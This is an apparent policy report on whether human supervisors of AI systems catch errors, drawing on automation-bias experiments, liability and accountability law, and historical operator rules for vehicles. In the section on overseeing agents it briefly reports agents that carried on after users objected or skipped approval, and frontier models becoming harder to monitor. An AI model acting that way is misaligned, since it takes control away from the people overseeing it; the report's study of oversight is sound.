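The safety of the clinic's patients depended on how many of the AI's errors the supervising doctor stopped. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how many machine errors people catch, mostly in laboratories and mostly with people who faced no penalty for missing one.

### Automation bias and wandering attention

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine even though better information contradicts it.

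In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both by having 80 students use a simple flight simulator. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch some gauges, and press a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

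The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked only 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid's reliability, so blind trust doesn't explain these errors. They still responded correctly to more of the 100 events than the unaided students did, about 89 against 84.

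Passive monitoring makes this worse. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) recounts Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the role they are worst at. The job gets duller as the machine improves. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, someone who checks 200 a day will come across about one error a week. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

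Students in a simulator have little reason to care about the result, so these experiments may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several of the studies reporting automation bias used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs.

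But wrong AI advice can mislead experts too, although experience helps. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which radiologists looked for cancer with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists fell from around 80% to about 22%, while that of very experienced radiologists fell to 45%.

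### Whether accountability makes people check

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick came close to testing the idea of a handler by telling some participants in a similar flight task that they would have to justify their performance. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task did not bring the same improvement. By analogy, a handler who is accountable only for processing speed or complete paperwork may check no better than one who is accountable for nothing.

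The effect was weaker among professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights, telling the pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but perhaps only because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. The instruction may also have added little because pilots already know they are responsible for their passengers' lives.

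Accountability may matter more when the machine is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify enemies in a simulated battle, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless they were accountable for their performance.

Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, report six experiments from 2026 with 1,370 participants. In one, people checked four AI-written social media posts for a clothes shop. Two contained mistakes, such as a claim that the shop was open all night. Some participants read that they had to verify everything and justify their decisions to a manager, while others read that a basic check would do. People who felt less accountable were more complacent, and complacent people approved more of the false posts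 but no more of the accurate ones.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the analysis uses how accountable people said they felt, rather than the instructions they were randomly assigned. Feeling accountable also had no significant direct effect on approving the false posts, only an indirect effect through complacency.

The later experiments suggest that a lack of accountability increases complacency most when the task is complicated and the workload heavy. Complacent people were also less inclined to accept wrong output if they were accountable for the result rather than for following the right procedure. That fits the finding from 2000 and is a reason to avoid a handler law that a firm could satisfy by keeping tidy records. But no participant in any of these experiments risked a fine or a professional ban, so the experiments can't show how much legal sanctions would add.

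### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Participants earned more if they chose applicants who had added up more numbers or repaid more money.

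About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

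The overseers did not correct the discrimination. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Participants who decided alone favoured women, whereas those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Yet participants often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants evidently still absorbed the generic AI's bias, because its advice was enough to reverse which gender they favoured. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) therefore went too far in reporting that overseers "largely ignored AI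 advice".

Participants in the experiment could override the AI but had little incentive to do so to prevent discrimination. Their pay rewarded picking productive or trustworthy applicants, and they faced no consequences for treating women or Italians unfairly. A handler who could lose their job over a discrimination claim might behave differently. But in follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. This suggests that giving employees a legal right to overrule a system may do little to prevent discrimination if their employer likes the results.

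### People and AI compared with either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together improved performance on tasks where people alone were better than the AI, and reduced it where the AI alone was better. As AI improves, there should be more tasks where the AI alone is better.

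An update covers 420 papers on generative AI, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read the papers, and humans checked small samples of the work. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scored at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results.

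These averages support the critics, but less strongly than they might seem to. The relevant test for a handler law is whether AI with a person beats AI alone, which is easier to pass than beating the better of the person or the AI working alone. Most of the experiments also measured ordinary performance, such as accuracy or quality, and a handler who slightly worsens the average decision could still be worth having if they prevent one disaster. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

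### Overseeing current AI agents

People overseeing agents have more to check than a single recommendation. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes contained a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, while others saw evidence of it but misread it.

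A better display may not be enough for handlers to catch an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people reading a log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly improved. A handler's confidence when approving work is therefore poor evidence that the work is sound.

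Humans can still notice things that agents don't. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments run by a human and a team of AI agents. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents, called "cogs". The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. Catching 12% of errors could be valuable if the agents would have missed them.

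In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, are becoming harder to monitor.

### When overriding does more harm than good

A handler can also overrule correct AI output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of oversight must measure both how many errors people catch and how much correct output they leave alone.

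Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Its handler corrects 60 of the 100, which is better than people managed in many of the experiments, but also wrongly overrides 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, or 198. With the 40 errors the handler missed, the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 238.

The handler may still be worthwhile, because some mistakes are worse than others. Let M be the cost of a missed error and W the cost of a wrongful override. Oversight pays only if

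60 × M > 198 × W

which means that a missed error must cost more than 3.3 times as much as a wrongful override. If the AI is wrong in a share e of its decisions, and the handler catches a share d of the errors and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct decisions, the general condition is

M/W > (1 − e)f / (e × d)

The table keeps d at 60% and f at 2% while the AI improves.

| AI errors per 10,000 decisions | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overridden | Oversight pays if a missed error costs more than |
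|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 190 | 0.6 overrides |
| 100 | 60 | 198 | 3.3 overrides |
| 10 | 6 | 200 | 33 overrides |
| 1 | 0.6 | 200 | 333 overrides |

Each tenfold fall in the AI's error rate makes the handler about ten times harder to justify. The effect could be worse in practice, because people pay less attention when errors are rare. A careful handler could offset this by overriding less. When the AI makes ten errors per 10,000 decisions, the handler would keep the limit at 3.3 by overriding about 20 correct decisions instead of 200.

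Wages raise the limit further. If a wrongful override costs €10 and each check takes 30 seconds at €32 an hour, oversight of the original system saves money only when a missed error costs more than €77, up from €33 without wages.

Whether a limit of 33 is high depends on the work. Missing a tumour may be hundreds of times worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan, but wrongly granting a €40 refund is about as bad as wrongly refusing one. Lawmakers could also reduce the harm from unnecessary overrides by letting the handler pause a decision and get a second opinion instead of reversing it at once.

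Checking fewer decisions can help even more. Suppose software can pick out the 500 riskiest of the 10,000 decisions, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. A handler who checks only those corrects 36 errors and wrongly overrides about nine correct decisions, so oversight now does more good than harm even if a missed error is only a quarter as harmful as a wrongful override. The handler misses the other 24 errors in this group, and the 40 errors outside it go unchecked. A law that required a human to approve every decision would rule out this arrangement.

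### Rubber stamps and moral crumple zones

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Green argues that such policies work as rubber stamps. Green also thinks the policies do harm, because the presence of a human reassures the public about faulty algorithms and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

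Green relies largely on experiments like the ones above and did not measure how many errors each policy prevented. But Green sensibly puts the burden of proof on the government office. A drug manufacturer has to show a medicines regulator that a drug works before selling it, whereas a government office can usually appoint an overseer without showing that the overseer catches errors.

When oversight fails, the overseer may also take the blame while the technology's reputation stays intact. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, much of the blame fell on the operators, although poorly designed controls or automation had left them confused about what was happening. These case histories show that blame can be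 misplaced, but they don't establish how often this happens.

Blame can also distort a handler's decisions. Suppose the handler in the worked example is punished for every missed error but never for a wrongful override. They become more suspicious, catching 75 errors instead of 60, but they also override 5% of the correct decisions instead of 2%, or 495 in total. The limit doubles from 3.3 to 6.6. The 15 extra corrections come with 297 extra wrongful overrides, so they are worthwhile only if a missed error is about 20 times as bad as a wrongful override. More vigilance doesn't inevitably lead to more wrongful overrides. In the shop experiment, more vigilant people did not reject more of the accurate posts, although they had only four posts to check and their careers were not at stake.

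### What makes oversight work better

Supporters of handlers can argue that many of these experiments tested badly organised oversight, in which untrained people had little time and no warning of problems. The evidence for this argument is mixed.

**Training** people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), a study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues. Adding a second crew member reduced neither. That is discouraging for rules that require two people to check, such as the AI Act's rule on biometric identification, though the Act requires them to confirm the match separately. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends standards for what users must understand about a system. Based on a comparison of Airbus and Boeing cockpits, it also warns that interfaces contribute to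 automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

People also need enough time and an easy way to make corrections. In a randomised experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* reports that making people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, but that people prefer designs that don't require this. A firm that chose its own oversight tools might therefore avoid the more effective designs.

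Authority to stop a system doesn't help if the system doesn't stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses incidents in which agents finished an action faster than anyone could react, never paused for approval, or carried on after the user objected. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished output will not reliably catch agents' errors, so people must be able to supervise agents while they work. That requires pauses before important actions and a stop control the agent can't ignore, and only the system's designers can provide these.

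The most promising changes give the human a different job from the machine's. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and generative AI did better together when they divided the work, though this comparison was exploratory and may reflect other differences between the experiments. The programmers' results also suggest dividing the work, since they missed silent defects but noticed failed tests. A firm might prevent more errors by paying for better automatic tests and having its handler investigate the failures than by asking the handler to reread everything.

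Sampled audits could show whether human oversight is working. Gaudeul and colleagues propose reviewing overseers' overrides for signs of bias, but did not test the idea. An employer could also add known errors to the handler's queue. With 50 planted errors, a handler who caught 30 would have an estimated detection rate of 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. To find 50 natural errors in a system that is wrong 1% of the time, auditors would need to recheck about 5,000 decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a difficulty in enforcing the AI Act, since it is hard to prove that an overseer was biased when nobody knows the right answer. Planted errors would ease this difficulty because the employer knows the right answer in advance.

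## Before-and-after studies of liability and accountability laws

Economists study the effects of the threat of a lawsuit, a professional ban or prison by measuring what changed after new laws and waves of litigation. None of this research covers AI handlers. Some of it covers named executives, but much of it covers only companies.

### How a natural experiment works

In a natural experiment, researchers subtract the change in firms that a law left alone from the change in the firms it affected:

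effect = (after − before, affected firms) − (after − before, unaffected firms)

Economists use "difference-in-differences" to compare the change in a group affected by a law with the change in an unaffected group. A recession that hits both groups equally doesn't affect the result. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the law. They also have to watch for spillovers. If a company moves one project from an affected product to an unaffected one, the gap between the two grows by two projects, although the total hasn't changed.

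### Lawsuits against the suppliers of medical implants

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) is a before-and-after study of a sudden rise in liability risk. The details are in an earlier version (Galasso and Luo, 2019).

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading US maker of implants for the jaw joint. Surgeons liked the implants at first, but then noticed that they were breaking up and damaging bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

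At about the same time, patients with silicone breast implants were suing the companies that supplied the implant materials. Many suppliers decided the implant business, a tiny part of their sales, was not worth the risk. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and about 60% of suppliers in an industry survey were unwilling to serve implant makers. Manufacturers of heart valves and pacemakers struggled to find materials because of another company's faulty jaw implant.

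Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. Before 1990, the average implant category had 0.52 fewer patents a year than the average category of other devices. From 1990, it had 1.08 fewer. Implant categories therefore had 36% fewer patents than the 1.54 a year they would have had if the gap had stayed the same. Patenting in the two groups had moved roughly in parallel before 1990, and the gap widened as suppliers withdrew. The comparison leaves out jaw and breast implants, the products that had failed, so a drop in patents for those products doesn't explain the wider gap.

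Companies that switched from implants to other devices explain little of the fall in patenting either. When companies that patented both are excluded, the fall is still 0.46 patents a year. Hospital records show no significant drop in implant operations, which is evidence against the possibility that frightened patients stopped wanting implants. Foreign manufacturers faced the same American patients and courts but could more easily buy materials abroad, and they cut their patenting less than US firms did.

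Patenting fell among implant makers of every size, by between 18% and 38%, with the six largest companies less affected than the rest. The suppliers' own research hardly suffered, and patents for the affected polymers did not fall, even at DuPont. Galasso and Luo estimate the loss from the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but this does not fully count the benefit of avoiding devices that would have failed like Vitek's.

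In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets suppliers of implant materials get a lawsuit dismissed early if they had no part in designing or making the implant and their material was not defective. Four or five years later, implant patenting returned to its old level relative to other devices. It did not rise above that level, which suggests the missing inventions were lost and not just delayed. The evidence that the Act caused the recovery is only suggestive, because manufacturers had also been finding new materials and promising to cover their suppliers' legal costs.

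This study can't isolate the effect of a named person, because no individual's duties changed. A handler at Vitek would not have helped DuPont much, because patients sued DuPont when Vitek could not pay damages. A handler law that did not address supplier liability would leave an AI developer exposed to similar lawsuits when a small customer went bankrupt.

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, since a few large companies supply many start-ups. But DuPont earned five cents an implant and left the testing to the manufacturer, whereas an AI developer that charges for every use of its model has more to lose by abandoning a group of customers. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can restrict risky uses instead. The danger seems greatest for small, risky uses that bring in little revenue.

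### When liability encourages research

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that, among US manufacturing firms, low to moderate liability costs were associated with more new products and very high costs with fewer. At the average level, liability costs raised R&D intensity, the share of a firm's resources that goes into research, by 15%. This is likely because firms can reduce their liability by inventing safer products.

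Viscusi and Moore compared firms with different liability costs and did not follow a change in the law. Liability may not have caused the difference in research spending, since firms with adventurous products might have both larger research budgets and larger insurance bills. But Galasso and Luo found a similar pattern in a 2017 study of changes in state law. When US states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, medical-device patenting fell, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want safer equipment.

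Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that lawsuits over one type of device reduced launches of that type but not of others. Companies did not patent less, and they appeared to develop safer devices. The outcome differed from the implant crisis, perhaps because a device maker can respond to a lawsuit by improving its design, whereas DuPont could not redesign Vitek's implant and its safest response was to leave the market.

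These studies also concern companies rather than individuals. They suggest that a handler law could encourage research into safer AI if it added a moderate cost that better design could reduce, for example by letting a firm with a more reliable system employ fewer supervisors. A law that required the same staff regardless of the system's safety would not encourage this research. The 36% fall in implant patents is probably a poor guide to a handler law's effect, because a firm knows a handler's salary in advance but not the cost of a wave of lawsuits.

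### Why the first device of its kind waits longest

Unclear rules can slow innovation even when nobody sues. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) measured how long the US Food and Drug Administration took to approve medical devices. The first device of a new kind took 7.2 months (34%) longer than later ones, which implies roughly 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimates that the delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

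Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell substantially once the FDA published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see. The first applicant seems to wait longer because the regulator is still learning how to evaluate the device. Small firms, which are least able to withstand the delay, were less likely to go first. According to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, Stern recommends publishing guidance promptly and communicating better with developers.

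*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) examined what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of medical device but not others. Firms developed more and better devices of the deregulated types, more firms entered the market, and the price of medical procedures fell. Small and inexperienced firms increased their innovation most. According to a summary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours less regulation, deregulation can also improve safety. However, the FDA presumably chose devices that it already understood well, so the result is weak evidence for lifting controls on AI agents, whose failures are much less familiar.

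The point about guidelines applies to a handler law, but the 7.2-month figure does not, because in both studies the approver was a government agency with a queue. If a law requires a "competent" supervisor without defining competence, the first firms to comply will have to find out what it means by trial and error, and small firms may prefer to let others go first.

### Chief executives who sign the accounts

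The best-known American law requiring named people to vouch for a company's output is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that they have checked the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to 20 if the act was wilful. In the terms used for AI, these executives are answerable persons, though they must also sign a certification for each report.

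Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking*, compared listed US companies with British and Canadian ones before and after the Act. Risk-taking fell significantly in the US companies relative to the others on several measures, as they invested less in research and equipment, held more cash, and had less volatile share prices. Critics of personal liability would predict this, since an executive who could go to prison over a failure but keeps only part of the profit from a success has reason to be cautious.

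But the same Act also tightened the rules on independent directors, created a new regulator for auditors and required costly audits of internal controls. Bargeron and colleagues mention independent directors and internal controls, as well as personal liability, as possible reasons for the fall. The comparison with Britain and Canada can't separate the effects of these changes, or fully remove the effect of the frauds, which might have made American boards more cautious without any new law. Less risk-taking is also not always a loss, since Enron's shareholders would have been better off with less of it.

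Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They found that its direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on smaller companies, but declined over time, partly because regulators changed how they applied it. Financial reporting seemed to improve, but they found only weak evidence that the Act caused the improvement. They considered the research on whether the Act reduced risk-taking, and on its overall value, inconclusive. The Act's effects are hard to isolate largely because it applied to nearly all listed American companies at almost the same time, leaving no good comparison group.

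One episode comes close to isolating the effect of an executive's signature. In June 2002, a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the top executives of several hundred of the largest companies to swear that their recent accounts were correct. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that the stock market hardly reacted to which companies' executives signed. Hirtle (2006) studied only banks, whose accounts are hard for outsiders to read, and found that their shares rose when their executives certified. A signature may therefore reassure people most when they can't check the product themselves, as with many AI systems. But both studies measured investors' reactions over a few days, so they can't show whether the executives took more care afterwards.

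An executive who signs accounts can also rely on detailed standards for what counts as a correct figure and on an outside auditor who checks the result, both of which an AI handler would lack. The accounts cover past events, whereas someone who certifies an AI agent has to vouch for its future behavior, including in situations it may meet that nobody tested.

### The British regime for senior managers

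Britain has gone further than the United States in assigning specific duties to individuals. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The resulting Senior Managers and Certification Regime applied to banks from March 2016, fully to insurers from December 2018, and to most other financial firms a year later. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, explains how the regime works in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

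Each senior manager must have a **statement of responsibilities**, which sets out the parts of the business they answer for. The operations chief, for example, answers for the firm's internal operations and technology. The firm also draws up a map of who is responsible for what, so that regulators can spot gaps. The PRA or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must approve senior managers before they start, but does not approve their decisions.

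Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and follows the rules, including when they delegate tasks. A manager does not break this duty just because something went wrong. The PRA considers the size and complexity of the firm, how the manager arranged and monitored any delegation, and how long they had been in the job. The duty therefore resembles a negligence standard applied to an individual, and it exists alongside the firm's own liability.

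A much larger group of staff below the senior managers, such as traders and some salespeople, could do serious harm. Their employer, not the regulator, must certify every year that they are fit for the job.

### What the evaluation can and can't show

For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA surveyed 140 of the banks and insurers it supervises, and 120 replied. It sent each firm one set of questions for the senior manager in charge of implementing the regime and another for the unit that implemented it. In both groups, about 95% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry.

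The main weakness of the PRA's survey is that the people who answered it were responsible for making the regime work, and were writing to the regulator that would judge whether they had. The PRA admits that such a survey calls for caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, a magazine article from a professional body, points out that the sample covered less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. This is a lesser problem, since the sample was balanced and 120 replies out of 140 is a good response.

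Some of the answers are more credible because they were unfavorable to the regime. Half the firms said it had made the industry more averse to risk, and some blamed this partly on uncertainty about how much they had to document. In an independent survey of bank staff by the Banking Standards Board, the share who agreed that their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This rise is encouraging, but it coincided with other reforms, and the survey had no comparison group.

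From 2016 to late 2019, the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime covered banks but not most investment managers and brokers, so researchers could have compared complaints, fines or losses in the two groups. The Prudential Regulation Authority's evaluation did not do this. Even such a comparison would measure the effect of the whole regime, including its rules on staff conduct and job references, not just senior managers' duties.

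Few managers have faced penalties. The PRA reported in 2020 that it had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and that most of the cases it had brought concerned breaches of older rules. Sheen reports in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* that the FCA had opened 34 investigations and completed one successful enforcement action in almost five years. Firms reported disciplining senior managers for misconduct only 16 times in about four and a half years, across some 7,850 senior posts.

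The low numbers could mean that managers are behaving well, as supporters can argue, or that regulators aren't carrying out their threats, as critics can. A ban from working in finance is so damaging to a banker that even a small chance of one might deter misconduct. The PRA also argues that most of the benefit comes from daily supervision. When it finds a problem, it increasingly asks the firm to name the manager who will fix it. Around 70% of its supervisors said in 2019 that the regime had helped them hold people to account.

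Most firms (83%) did not blame the regime for difficulty filling senior jobs. A few found it hard to recruit heads of operations and risk, and some reported trouble attracting people from technology, where such duties are unfamiliar. They also said demand for those skills was high anyway. Firms would probably need the same kinds of people under an AI handler law.

### Reforms to reduce the burden

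After ten years of the Senior Managers & Certification Regime, the British government decided to keep senior managers answerable but cut much of the paperwork. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), HM Treasury, the finance ministry, set a joint target with the regulators to halve the regime's burden. Firms had told the Treasury that annual certification required thousands of assessments and had become a formality. A small minority disagreed, arguing that certification encouraged responsibility among less senior staff.

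A first set of changes took effect on 24 April 2026. Previously, if a senior manager left unexpectedly, a stand-in could serve for 12 weeks, and the firm had to get a replacement approved in that time. Now the firm only has to apply for approval in that time. According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the median time to approve a manager fell from 62 days to 28 in the year before these changes. So a regulator can more than halve approval times by working faster, without changing what it requires of managers.

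The second set goes further. On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA estimates could save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). If all of that saving came from certification, it would be about £1,650 a person. Far fewer senior roles would need enhanced checks by regulators, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026). For some posts, firms would do their own checks and notify the regulator. Managers appointed this way would have the same duties as the others, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could get through.

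Parliament has to change the law first. The government included the necessary amendments in its financial services legislation, according to the law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (Salem and Borley, 2026) still described that legislation as a bill on 4 November.

The reforms give some indication of which parts of the regime would be worth copying in a handler law. Ministers and regulators who strongly wanted to cut costs concluded that they could do without the annual certificates but not the senior manager rules. This is a political judgment rather than a measurement, and regulators have an interest in keeping a tool they find useful. Still, they expect most of the savings to come from a requirement that covers many people, and the rules they are keeping cover few.

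### Senior managers who answer for AI

British regulators have considered using the same regime for AI. The PRA had issued guidance on senior managers' responsibilities for automated trading by 2020. In a 2022 discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked whether firms should have to give one senior manager a specific responsibility for AI. Most respondents considered the existing regime sufficient, according to the regulators' 2023 summary of the replies.

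There is a good case for making department heads, rather than a single AI manager, responsible for the AI their departments use. A bank may use AI to approve loans, detect fraud and answer customers, and the head of lending probably understands loan approval better than a "head of AI" would. Having a single AI manager could also let the other managers stop worrying about AI. But if several departments share a faulty model, each manager may assume that another has tested it. A statement of responsibilities can deal with this only if it names someone to answer for the shared model.

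In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish guidance by the end of the year on how its rules apply to AI, including what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. At present, managers have to guess what counts as reasonable steps. Suppose a bank's AI agent wrongly freezes 3,000 accounts over a weekend. The operations chief would have a strong defence if they had tested the agent on old cases, limited how many accounts it could freeze in a day and kept someone on call, but not if they had approved it after a sales demonstration and ignored two complaints. Most managers will be somewhere in between, and may not know in advance how much testing is enough or how well they personally have to understand the model.

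Because managers choose the precautions, the duty can still make sense when an agent becomes too fast for anyone to check. But it depends on a kind of regulator that most users of AI don't have. A bank needs a licence, and its regulator can question its managers regularly and ban them from the whole industry. A shop that uses an agent to order stock has no such regulator, and a manager it dismisses can take a similar job at another shop.

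## Case histories of road vehicles and drones that had to have a human operator

Road and aviation authorities have often required companies that run self-driving cars or drones to have a human accompany or control the machine. These case histories cover years of real use, though authorities usually introduced or lifted the requirement along with other rules.

### A walker ahead of the engine

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a crew of at least three for any self-propelled vehicle on a public road. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn people with horses, help them pass, and signal the driver to stop when necessary. The walker acted as a supervisor who could halt the vehicle but did not steer it. The Act also limited speeds to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns.

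Parliament had in mind traction engines, heavy steam-powered machines used mostly on farms. People feared that they would frighten horses, block narrow lanes and kill someone. The duty did not stop farmers from using them. Foreman-Peck's *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* puts the number of threshing machines with traction engines on British roads in the 1890s at perhaps 8,000. Following somebody on foot made little difference to a slow machine that already needed a crew, but it deprived the petrol car of its main attraction, speed. A 12-mile journey takes three hours at 4 mph and 51 minutes at 14 mph.

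Parliament abolished the red flag in 1878, according to Motor Sport Magazine's *Red Flag* (2014), although many people believe it did so in 1896. After 1878, someone still had to walk at least 20 yards ahead of the vehicle and help with horses if needed. In January 1896 a Kent policeman saw William Arnold drive past in an imported Benz at about 8 mph with nobody walking in front, and caught up with him half an hour later. The case cost Arnold more than £4 in fines and legal costs.

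Later that year, the UK's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted most vehicles under three tons from the old restrictions, so they no longer needed a person walking ahead. The Act set their speed limit at 14 mph and allowed local authorities to lower it.

Historians disagree about how much the old law mattered. Foreman-Peck argues that it markedly reduced the incentive to invent in Britain until 1896. Parliament relaxed the law quickly once people campaigned against it, but nobody campaigned for the product before it existed, and by then inventors abroad had a lead. Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic* also attributes a delay to the Acts, but of only a few years, and reports nearly 400,000 vehicles in Britain by 1914. Other historians consider the law unimportant and instead cite Britain's cheap coal and efficient steam engines, the failure of large engineering firms to make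 cars, and a preference for fine workmanship over mass production.

Foreman-Peck's count of firms that started making cars between 1895 and 1904 partly supports both sides. Britain had 334, slightly more than France's 322, so entrepreneurs were not discouraged for long. But the number of firms is weak evidence of how many cars they made or how good the cars were, and French makers had a head start. Germany had only 94 firms, although Germans had invented the car and faced no comparable restrictions. France also had better roads than the United States, where bad roads outside the cities held the car back.

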